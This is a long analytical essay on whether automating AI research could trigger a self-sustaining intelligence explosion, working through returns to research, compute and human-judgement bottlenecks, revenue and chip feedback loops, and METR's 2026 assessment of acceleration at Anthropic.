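This calculation's weak point is its assumption that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the amount of AI research. Under Chinchilla's even split, a method that halves both the size of a model and its training text cuts the compute needed for training to a quarter, but the compute needed to run the model only to a half. Doubling training efficiency this way lets the same chips run only 1.4 times as many copies. If the number of copies were all that mattered, the return to research would have to exceed 2 to sustain acceleration. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the compute needed for training and for running models nevertheless falls at similar rates, because some other methods reduce only the compute needed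 to run a model.

Developers can also use the gain to train a more capable model instead of running more copies of an old one, and extra copies can't always substitute for a better model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, under the usual modeling assumptions, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. It therefore treats capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as output per unit of compute on those tasks.

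Cunningham and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by splitting the condition into three factors:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Each effect is an elasticity. If the return to research is 1, the other two factors must multiply to more than 1 to sustain acceleration, so a 1% gain in efficiency must raise total research effort, human and AI combined, by more than 1%. In a METR research note, two of the paper's authors call the link from capability to the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain in the model.

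### Why full automation does not settle the question

Whether acceleration is sustained depends on what happens after each further improvement, while automation mainly changes the amount of research. Good's argument nevertheless starts from a machine that can do everything, and many people still treat the full automation of AI research as the point where an intelligence explosion begins.

Suppose efficiency doubles every 8 months, and full automation then multiplies research effort by ten. With λ equal to 1, the next doubling takes 0.8 months. If the return to research is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and the ninth takes 8.6 months, which is slower than before automation. Feedback this weak produces a one-off speed-up but can't keep progress accelerating. Society would still have to cope with about two years of very fast progress, because the first eight doublings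 take only 23 months and raise efficiency 256-fold, compared with about sevenfold at the old pace.

The size of the initial jump is uncertain too. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing power used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first AI systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of reasoning to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do only as much research as a few thousand experts. As a rough guess, Forethought expected automation to shorten the doubling time of AI software efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

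Full automation is not strictly necessary either. Suppose total research effort depends on AI with an elasticity of 0.6 and on human labour with an elasticity of 0.4, and AI's contribution again grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Doubling efficiency then multiplies research effort by 2^0.6, or 1.5, with the same human staff. If the return to research is 2, the strength of the loop is

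2 × 0.6 = 1.2

which is above the threshold although people still do a substantial part of the work. With a return of 1, the same amount of AI help would give only 0.6.

This example assumes that more AI work can always make up for a fixed number of people. If only people could do some tasks, those tasks would hold back the rest, and AI's elasticity would fall below 0.6 as its contribution grew. But the share of tasks that AI can do may also rise, and while it does, progress can speed up even if the loop would be too weak with a constant share. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances fast enough. The share of tasks that AI can do cannot exceed 100%, so the acceleration is temporary unless the loop has become strong enough to sustain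 it by then.

### Estimates of the return to research

To make these estimates, researchers need to know how fast a technology improved and how fast research effort grew. In *Estimating Idea Production*, a 2024 paper for Epoch AI, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho examined several kinds of software. The table gives their results as Forethought reports them, followed by estimates for broader categories.

| Software | Return to research | Origin |
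|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming (a common type of optimization) | 1.1 | Epoch AI |
| Training of image recognition models | about 1.4 | Epoch AI |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 | Epoch AI |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Forethought |
| Language models | about 1 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| AI software, with hardware fixed | 0.5–2 | Forethought |
| AI software, with limited compute for experiments | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | Davidson and Houlden, cited by Forethought |

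The figure for algorithms in general shows how rough such estimates can be. In one study, the median algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. Forethought had no count of the people who worked on those algorithms, so it used the growth of programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States, around 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives 4, but Forethought warns against relying on this number because most programmers do not invent algorithms.

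For language models, Cunningham and colleagues use Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Research effort is harder to measure because it combines people with compute, so they add up the growth rates of the inputs, weighting each by its share of spending. This works if companies spend well, because the last dollar then buys the same amount of research whether it is spent on staff or chips.

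They do not know the shares and assume that effort has also tripled each year, but other figures they cite support the assumption. The staff of leading AI companies grew 2–3x a year and the supply of chips 3.3x, while researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If staff grew 2.5x and compute made up the other two thirds, then

(1/3) × ln 2.5 + (2/3) × ln 3.3 ≈ 1.10

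which corresponds to growth of 3.0x a year. The return to research is therefore ln 3 / ln 3, or 1, exactly at the threshold.

That result is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. The next table keeps research effort growing at 3x a year but uses other rates of efficiency growth that researchers have proposed for language models.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research |
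|---|---|
| 1.5x (pretraining at small scale) | 0.4 |
| 2.5x (pretraining at frontier scale) | 0.8 |
| 3x (pretraining) | 1.0 |
| 3.5x (all methods) | 1.1 |
| 6x (benchmark capability) | 1.6 |
| 10x (all methods) | 2.1 |

Past progress is thus uncertain enough that the return could be well below or well above 1. More recent data may not help much, because the ratio of growth rates equals the return only while progress is steady. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Total research effort is therefore probably growing faster than before, and the effect of that faster growth on algorithmic efficiency may not have appeared yet.

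Forethought thinks that measures of efficiency miss much of the improvement in AI software. Methods applied after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better tools, multiply the gains from better training algorithms, which might double the estimated return. New capabilities that do not appear as efficiency gains might double it again. With these adjustments, Forethought's range is about 1 to 4. It then lowers this to 0.5 to 2 because all the historical gains came while compute was growing, so more and larger experiments may have produced some of the gains attributed to researchers.

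Both upward adjustments are judgements rather than measurements. The dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found has since strengthened the case for the downward adjustment. Values near the top of Forethought's range are therefore less likely, but a return above 1 is still possible for methods that work at the scale already reached.

The underlying formula is also an assumption. It implies that each doubling of cumulative effort brings the same number of doublings in efficiency. The costs of transistors and solar panels have followed a similar pattern for decades, falling by a constant proportion each time cumulative production doubled. But those trends are based on production rather than research, and Forethought concedes that some other relationship might describe AI better.

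The return also has to fall eventually, since research cannot extract unlimited capability from a fixed set of chips. Forethought sees no reason why this limit should lie just above human ability. It expects a return above 1 to be more likely if AI automates research soon, while many improvements remain to be found. In its other note, Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that feedback through software alone would keep accelerating progress, assuming full automation and no human obstacles such as regulation.

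### The loop through revenue

In practice, revenue from better models would also pay for more compute. When Cunningham and colleagues include this, the condition for acceleration becomes

core loop + training loop + research loop > 1

The core loop is the product of three factors given earlier. Revenue pays for compute and data in the training loop, and for experiments and running AI researchers in the research loop. Loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration alone may sustain it together.

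A rough example shows how much difference money could make. AI companies' revenue has grown about 3x a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and effective compute may have grown 15x a year. If better models caused all the growth in revenue, its elasticity with respect to effective compute would be ln 3 / ln 15, or 0.4. If they caused only half, because customers also take time to adopt existing models, the elasticity would be 0.2, which is also the strength of the training loop if data is left out. With a return to research of 1 and two thirds of research spending going to compute, the research loop would have a strength of 0.2 × 2/3, or 0.13. The core loop would then need a strength of only 0.67, instead of 1, to sustain acceleration.

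This calculation assumes that a company's compute can grow in proportion to its revenue. One company can buy more chips without raising their price much, but if all its competitors do the same, the price rises and each dollar buys less. For the economy as a whole, the loop still seems very weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

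### The loops through chip design and production

AI could also help design better chips. Research on chips has had a much higher return than research on software. Between 2006 and 2022, the cost of computing on graphics chips halved about five times each time cumulative spending on research and development doubled, according to an earlier estimate by Tom Davidson that Forethought cites. Engineers have long used computers to design new chips, so some feedback already existed. It did not lead to an explosion because people did most of the research, and their number did not rise automatically when chips improved. A high return to research can lead to an explosion only if the technology also does enough of the research.

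Forethought starts from the figure of 5 and attributes 60% of it, or 3, to human thinking, which AI could replace. It doubles this to 6 because better chips allow both more AI researchers and more capable ones. It then lowers the estimate to about 4 because returns should fall over time, and somewhat further because experts believe current chip technology is approaching physical limits. The doubling and the reductions are guesses, but the estimate would have to be too high by a factor of almost four for the true value to be below 1.

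If robots could also build chip factories and more robots, production would become a feedback loop. Twice as many robots could build twice as many new ones in the same time, so their number would grow exponentially even without better technology. Any improvement in the robots would make growth faster than exponential, while a shortage of raw materials would make it slower. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic theory, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise economic growth even without automated research, while automating research alone might not.

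Improvements in one field can also speed up research in another. Suppose that making software 1% more efficient raises new progress by 0.7% in software and 0.4% in chip design, and that making chips 1% better raises it by 0.7% in chip design and 0.4% in software. Neither field could sustain acceleration by itself, but if both improve by 1%, new progress in each rises by 0.7% + 0.4% = 1.1%, which is enough. Davidson and colleagues extend this condition to any number of fields and include feedback through the economy.

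In their simulation, which is based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other fields leads to a singularity within six years. A singularity here means the point where output in the model becomes infinite, so the warning about the 62 months also applies to the six years. The simulation also starts with software research already fully automated. It suggests that even a little automation in other fields can matter a great deal if software is already close to the threshold.

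Forethought gives rough probabilities that each loop, or combination of loops, would keep accelerating progress once AI has taken over the work in it, again leaving aside human obstacles.

| Loops | Probability of accelerating progress |
|---|---|
| Software | about 50% |
| Chip technology | about 65% |
| Chip production | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

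If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be 97%. Forethought's estimate of 90% is lower because the same facts could weaken all of them. For example, if greater intelligence turned out not to help much with research, software and chips would both improve more slowly.

The order of these probabilities is better supported than their values, which come from what Forethought calls a rough research note. The loop most likely to sustain acceleration is the slowest to start, because it needs factories, mines and robots that can build them. Feedback through software could begin on chips that developers already own, but the available estimates put its chance of sustaining acceleration close to even.

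## What could weaken the feedback

The estimates that put the software loop close to the threshold mostly assume that ideas are the only thing research can run short of. Researchers also need chips for experiments, good judgement, training data, time and permission. A shortage of any of these could prevent self-sustaining acceleration, delay it, or cap it once it has started. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no significant bottlenecks to further progress at that company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Outsiders have to judge the objections from much more limited public data.

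### Experiment compute

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. If AI systems multiply the number of researchers by ten while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a tenth as much compute for experiments. Labour and compute are substitutes if more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for example by designing them better or dropping weak ideas sooner, and complements if the extra researchers mostly wait for chips.

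Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Values above 1 mean substitutes and values below 1 mean complements. In the standard formula, with equal weight on both inputs, research effort is

R = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

E is experiment compute and L is research labour. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of E × L. In the table, E stays at one unit while L increases from one unit.

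| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10x the researchers | With 1,000x the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 4.6x | 330x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1x | 1x |

With complements, research effort has a ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.5, it can never more than double, however many AI researchers join.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how self-sustaining acceleration depends on σ. If σ is above 1, a return to research above 1 is enough. If σ is exactly 1, the return multiplied by labour's share of research spending has to exceed 1. With two thirds of the money going to compute, the return itself would have to exceed 3. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found central estimates of the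 return between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI. Multiplying these by labour's one-third share would reduce them to between 0.4 and 0.6. If σ is below 1, adding AI labour cannot sustain acceleration. Sustained acceleration would then require progress to speed up even with a fixed team of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared each company's research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. The estimate was 2.58, which suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes. But a company that trains larger models may also need larger experiments. In another version, they therefore divided each company's research compute by its training compute to estimate how many near-frontier experiments it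 could run. The estimate was then −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that research needs compute and labour in fixed proportions.

The two versions give different results because the price of an operation fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose. If operations become ten times cheaper while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, an experiment that uses a fixed fraction of the operations in those runs costs ten times as much. Over the years in the data, companies shifted their spending from staff to compute. This looks like substitution when compute is measured in operations, because companies bought far more of something that had become cheaper. When compute is measured in experiments, they spent more on something that had become more expensive, as people do when they can't manage without it.

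Neither estimate is reliable. If operations were the right measure, accounting for training compute should not have changed the result, but it removed the effect. Calculating compute prices differently also lowered the 2.58 estimate to 0.89, on the complements side of the threshold, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results as similar. The version with experiments depends more heavily on a weak assumption, that research compute was a third of training compute for every company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they based this share on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong.

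Better algorithms do not remove this bottleneck by themselves, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier training runs in the same proportion. Learning from smaller experiments would help more. A company that can draw reliable conclusions from runs a thousandth the size of its largest model can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. But this is a one-off gain unless AI systems keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs. Scaling laws show that such extrapolation is possible, but it can go wrong, as it did with Kaplan's mistaken advice on model size.

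Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are the best way to make progress on the question. A company could give its research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many improvements each finds. It could also test how well methods discovered in small runs work in large ones, though only a few companies can afford the largest tests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of labour as well, using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

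If experiments and labour are strong complements, a shortage of compute prevents self-sustaining acceleration through software alone. Automation would still bring a one-off speed-up, but further gains would require new chips. If they are substitutes, the shortage only weakens the acceleration. The evidence so far is not enough to tell which is true.

### Human judgement

Suppose a research project takes 100 days of work, and AI can do everything except choose the question and judge the results, which takes a person 10 days. If AI does its share s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

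1/(0.1 + 0.9/s)

| Speed of AI on its 90% | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 19 days | 5.3x |
| 100x | 10.9 days | 9.2x |
| Instant | 10 days | 10x |

A fixed remainder of 10% therefore limits the gain to tenfold. Research would become much faster, but its pace could not keep rising.

Researchers can soften this limit by reorganising their work. Instead of asking an expert which of ten ideas is best, for example, they could have AI systems test all ten. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for the most that research effort can grow when AI labour is unlimited:

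maximum gain = (share of tasks that only people can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one research task can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, a 10% remainder again limits the maximum gain to 10. At 0.61, a value from an economic model by Epoch AI, the maximum is about 370. If AI labour is limited to 100 times the human staff, the same model gives a gain of about 68. However, testing ten ideas instead of one takes more experiments, so this kind of substitution depends on having enough compute.

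The share of work left to people may also shrink. The paper compares the growth of METR's time horizon with how long people took to do the 96 tasks used to measure it. It estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. A remainder of 10% would fall to 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two, raising the strictest limit from 10 to 25 and then 62. In this model, people would always have some work left, but progress could still keep accelerating.

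Sustained acceleration requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to at least double the maximum set by human-only tasks. The central estimate is that each doubling of effort doubles that maximum 3.45 times, an 11-fold increase, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22 doublings. The amount of research that AI systems do per unit of compute must also grow fast enough, because automating more tasks leaves fewer chips for each one. Human-only tasks were the sole obstacle to sustained acceleration in 7% of 200,000 simulations, while slow growth in AI research per unit of compute was the sole obstacle in 37%.

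These percentages depend on two doubtful assumptions. The time horizon has grown partly because of more training compute, and the paper attributes only 46% of the growth to better methods. If training compute stopped growing, the time horizon would take more than nine months to double, compared with 131 days recently. The model also measures a task's difficulty by its length. Deciding that a project is hopeless may take an expert five minutes and still be harder for an AI system than a week of programming.

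Direct evidence on judgement is mixed. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes a study in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished conference submissions, and the researchers behind those submissions graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but used feedback poorly and did not abandon approaches that were clearly failing. By contrast, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a study in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. The two results are compatible, because ranking ideas that someone has already written down is probably easier than noticing that one's own project has failed.

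Salvaggio also argues that many copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of a model's strategies, which gives this some support. A million AI researchers repeating one another's work would contribute far less than a million pursuing different ideas. Developers could vary the models or their instructions, but there is little evidence on how well that works in research.

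The need for human judgement limits how much AI progress can accelerate if the part of the work that requires it stays fixed, but only delays the acceleration if that part keeps shrinking. Whether it shrinks fast enough depends on how quickly AI improves at the tasks with the least data.

### Growth spurts

AI will probably help much more with some parts of AI development than with others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boost where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and a smaller one where it takes many, such as designing a new network architecture. This uneven help could cause what they call growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then slows again.

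Some improvements have a low ceiling. A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip. If it runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, even a perfect replacement can only double its speed. Other improvements have no obvious ceiling but matter less and less. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55, a gain of 1.8x. Another tenfold improvement reduces it to 50.5, a further gain of only 9%. The total gain can't exceed 2x, because the other process still uses 50 units.

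While the gains last, the feedback may be strong enough to meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. It then weakens as the process that hasn't improved comes to account for most of the cost.

Past progress offers some support for this objection. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most past efficiency gains at the frontier came from the switch to transformers and from Chinchilla's way of dividing compute between model size and training data. Researchers had to test both changes at several scales before they could trust them. Faster code, which is easy to check, contributed very little in the training contest they studied.

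But one spurt of progress may follow another. Ten separate improvements that each double overall efficiency would together raise it about a thousandfold, even if each then reached its limit. The spurt would also continue if AI systems learned to improve the part that was holding back the rest. So although uneven help from AI limits the gain from each kind of improvement, it limits progress as a whole only if AI remains unable to help with an essential part.

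### Narrow capability and scarce data

An AI system can improve the next AI system without being good at law, medicine or running a shop. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow capabilities useful for improving algorithms from the broad ones that affect economic output. Their condition for accelerating algorithmic efficiency includes only the narrow ones.

Broad capability may still fall behind if a given gain in efficiency raises it by less and less. Suppose the feedback has a total strength of 1.1, so algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. Suppose also that the elasticity of broad capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency falls by 0.2% for every 1% gain in efficiency. The corresponding total for broad capability is

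1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9

This is below the threshold, so growth in broad capability slows down while research on algorithms speeds up.

Scarce data is a likely cause of such a gap. In maths and programming, reinforcement learning on checked answers can partly make up for a shortage of human text. In biology, progress may depend on real experiments, which are slower, noisier and more expensive. AI research is closer to programming, since an agent can change a training method and measure whether the model learns faster. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to limit the benefits of the feedback to subjects where results are easy to check than to prevent the feedback altogether.

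Evidence of acceleration may have the same bias. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence from Anthropic involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work. Salvaggio argues that progress on such tasks does not imply progress in the other abilities self-improvement needs. This is a fair objection to treating test scores as proof, but those abilities may still be improving, and skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to others.

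AI research can still accelerate if AI capability is narrow, but narrow capability delays or limits the effects on the rest of the economy. It also weakens the feedback loop through revenue, because most customers pay for broad usefulness. Governments and businesses might then see little change while AI companies rapidly improve their research systems.

### The time that training takes

Even an unlimited number of researchers would have to wait for training runs, which can take three months or more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates that progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if the return to research stayed at the level of Ho and Whitfill's average estimates and nothing else slowed progress. At that rate, the three months of a single training run would be enough time for two and a half years of progress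 at today's pace.

Faster progress would also make long training runs go out of date sooner. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, the best methods at the end of a three-month run are 1.3 times as efficient as those at the start. If it doubles every month, they are eight times as efficient. Developers would then have a strong reason to train for less time, and better methods would make that possible. On the same chips, a method that is twice as efficient reaches a given capability in six weeks instead of three months, and one four times as efficient does so in three weeks. A developer who shortens runs this way gives up part of the gain in capability.

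Developers can also keep improving an existing model through further training and better tools instead of starting again. Nobody has direct evidence of how far either approach could go. Some research steps must happen in sequence, so adding more AI researchers cannot shorten them.

A minimum length for each cycle would rule out infinite progress in a finite time, but not acceleration. Suppose every cycle takes three months, and efficiency doubles in the first, quadruples in the second and grows eightfold in the third. Progress accelerates even though developers complete only four cycles a year. Training time therefore delays the feedback and limits how suddenly it can speed up progress, but does not prevent it.

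### Pauses and regulation

People can also slow the loop deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies won't necessarily hand research over to AI, even if it can do the work as well and as cheaply as people. Regulation or slow adoption could keep people in the process for longer.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* proposes that governments consider making further development conditional on safety measures, limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and preparing to pause particular research work in data centres. A temporary pause mainly delays progress, and the delay is shorter than the pause if researchers keep finding better methods while training is suspended. A yearly limit on capability gains would replace acceleration with a steady pace for as long as governments enforced it. But they would first have to agree on how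 to measure capabilities, and the choice matters because the same progress can look steady on one scale and accelerating on another.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and US President Donald Trump disagreed. A voluntary slowdown is hard to maintain because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to competitors that don't. Governments that restrict their own companies face the same problem with other countries.

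Secrecy is a weaker check on the feedback. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the company had withheld what was driving its speed-up partly because publishing it could help others go faster. This may delay competitors, who have to find the same methods themselves, but it does not slow the company that already has them. It also makes a limit on the pace of research harder to enforce, because regulators cannot see how fast the work is moving.

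## Whether capability growth has accelerated

Most of the data on the pace of AI research is inside the companies that do it. The scores of released models are public, however, and can be compared with the pace that steady inputs would produce. Suppose training compute grows 4.5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, in line with the usual estimates. Effective compute then grows 13.5x a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the ECI rises 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e, so steady scaling should add

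6.5 × (ln 4.5 + ln 3) ≈ 9.8 + 7.1 ≈ 17 points a year

Their slope may be too high for this purpose because it probably includes part of the gain from better methods, which the formula then counts twice. The slope that Ho and colleagues found within generations of LLaMA models avoids most of this problem. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on Ho and colleagues' original scale and about 24 points apart on the published ECI. The LLaMA slope of 0.39 units per tenfold increase in compute therefore equals about 9 ECI points, or 3.9 points per factor of e. The table gives the predicted ECI points per year for both slopes, assuming compute grows 4.5x a year.

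| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | At 6.5 points per factor of e | At 3.9 points per factor of e |
|---|---|---|
| 3x (pretraining) | 17 | 10 |
| 6x (benchmark capability) | 21 | 13 |
| 10x (all methods) | 25 | 15 |

These predictions differ so much that the measured pace alone is weak evidence of whether anything unusual is happening. A change in the pace is better evidence, because an error in the slope affects the periods before and after the change equally.

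### The break in 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, around 90% faster than before. The earlier pace was therefore about 8 points a year.

Training compute grew at a similar rate in both periods, so better methods probably account for most of the difference. If multiplying compute by e adds 3.9 points, algorithmic efficiency would have grown about 1.7x a year before the break and 10x a year after it. If it adds 6.5 points, compute growth alone would have added 9.8 points a year before the break, which is more than the best models gained. This is another reason to prefer the lower slope.

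Feedback is an unlikely cause of the 2024 break. The best models of early 2024 could complete programming tasks that take a person a few minutes, which is not enough to double the pace of a research programme. Reasoning models are a better explanation. The first, OpenAI's o1, came out later that year, but the fitted date of the break can easily be several months off because only a few models set a new record in any year.

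In April 2026, Epoch AI compared this explanation with others by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then checked how well each curve predicted later scores, mainly those of the following six months. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the ECI, on the logarithm of the time horizon and on an index of mathematics tests. This favours a single change of pace over continuing acceleration. But several upward-bending curves also did well on individual measures, so the evidence is inconclusive.

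The three measures that showed acceleration all concentrate on maths and programming, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect.

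The newest public models have continued at the pace set in 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. These scores show no sign of a second break in the trend, but companies may have better unreleased models.

Revenue appears to have accelerated more clearly, at least partly because Anthropic is growing faster than OpenAI and makes up a rising share of the total. According to Todd, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8x in the first part of 2026. OpenAI has been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic about 10x. Combined growth can rise in this way even if each company grows at a constant rate. For example, if one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5x every year, while another starts with 10%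 and grows 10x, their combined revenue grows 4.2x in the first year, 5.1x in the second and 6.6x in the third.

### The time horizon

METR's time horizon estimates also show faster progress. The newsletter Understanding AI lists them for several leading models, and the table adds the doubling time implied by each step.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
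| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.0 months |

METR fits its trends to many more models. In January 2026, it put the horizon's doubling time at about 196 days for the full series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Constant growth would have produced about the same doubling time in all three periods. But a single speed-up in 2024 would also produce this pattern, without any further acceleration, because a trend that starts later includes less of the slow period. In March, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling or one month of progress at the fastest of these rates.

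The longest horizons are much less certain. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time, and it has few tasks that long. If a model's odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, a model with a 32-hour horizon would complete 67% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 64-hour horizon would complete 80%. Doubling the horizon would therefore add less than one expected success across six 16-hour tasks.

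The same problem has affected shorter horizons. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that the two-to-four-hour range contained only six tasks, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed them all. These failures pulled METR's fitted curve well below the model's success rate on tasks of half an hour to two hours. The post also argues that a developer could raise a model's horizon by training it on such contests.

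Long task horizons on benchmarks may also be poor evidence of what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that the systems complete much shorter tasks in practice than forecasts based on METR's chart suggest. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which matters because a constant gap would be compatible with any rate of progress. From June to October, the length of research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than those forecasts predicted. This is good evidence against a rapid general acceleration at OpenAI, although four months is a short period. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures.

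### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence for a second break comes from Anthropic's internal data. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with employees. METR took no payment but received free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

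Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access to its data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of the data, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. METR could also see which employees had contributed to particular advances. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide information it considered too sensitive.

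METR published its conclusions on 5 November. Before seeing the data, it thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to increase enormously. After seeing the data, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

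The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, says Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two (October 2023 to October 2025).

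In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user reanalyzes METR's chart and estimates the new trend at about 29 AECI points a year. Dividing by the 1.9-fold speed-up gives an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. That is close to what Epoch AI found for the best public models after April 2024, so the new trend would be a second speed-up, after the one that reasoning models probably caused.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the second speed-up. If compute kept growing 4.5x a year, algorithmic efficiency would have had to grow about 19x a year instead of 2.3x to produce the speed-up, assuming a slope of 6.5 points per factor of e. The lower slope gives an even higher figure. These numbers are too rough to use as estimates, but they show how much faster methods would have to improve for overall progress to double.

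METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. On the figures above, Anthropic gains 14 more points a year than before. If METR's guess is right, AI accounts for 11 of those points and other causes for 3, so without AI's contribution the pace would be only about 1.2 times the old one.

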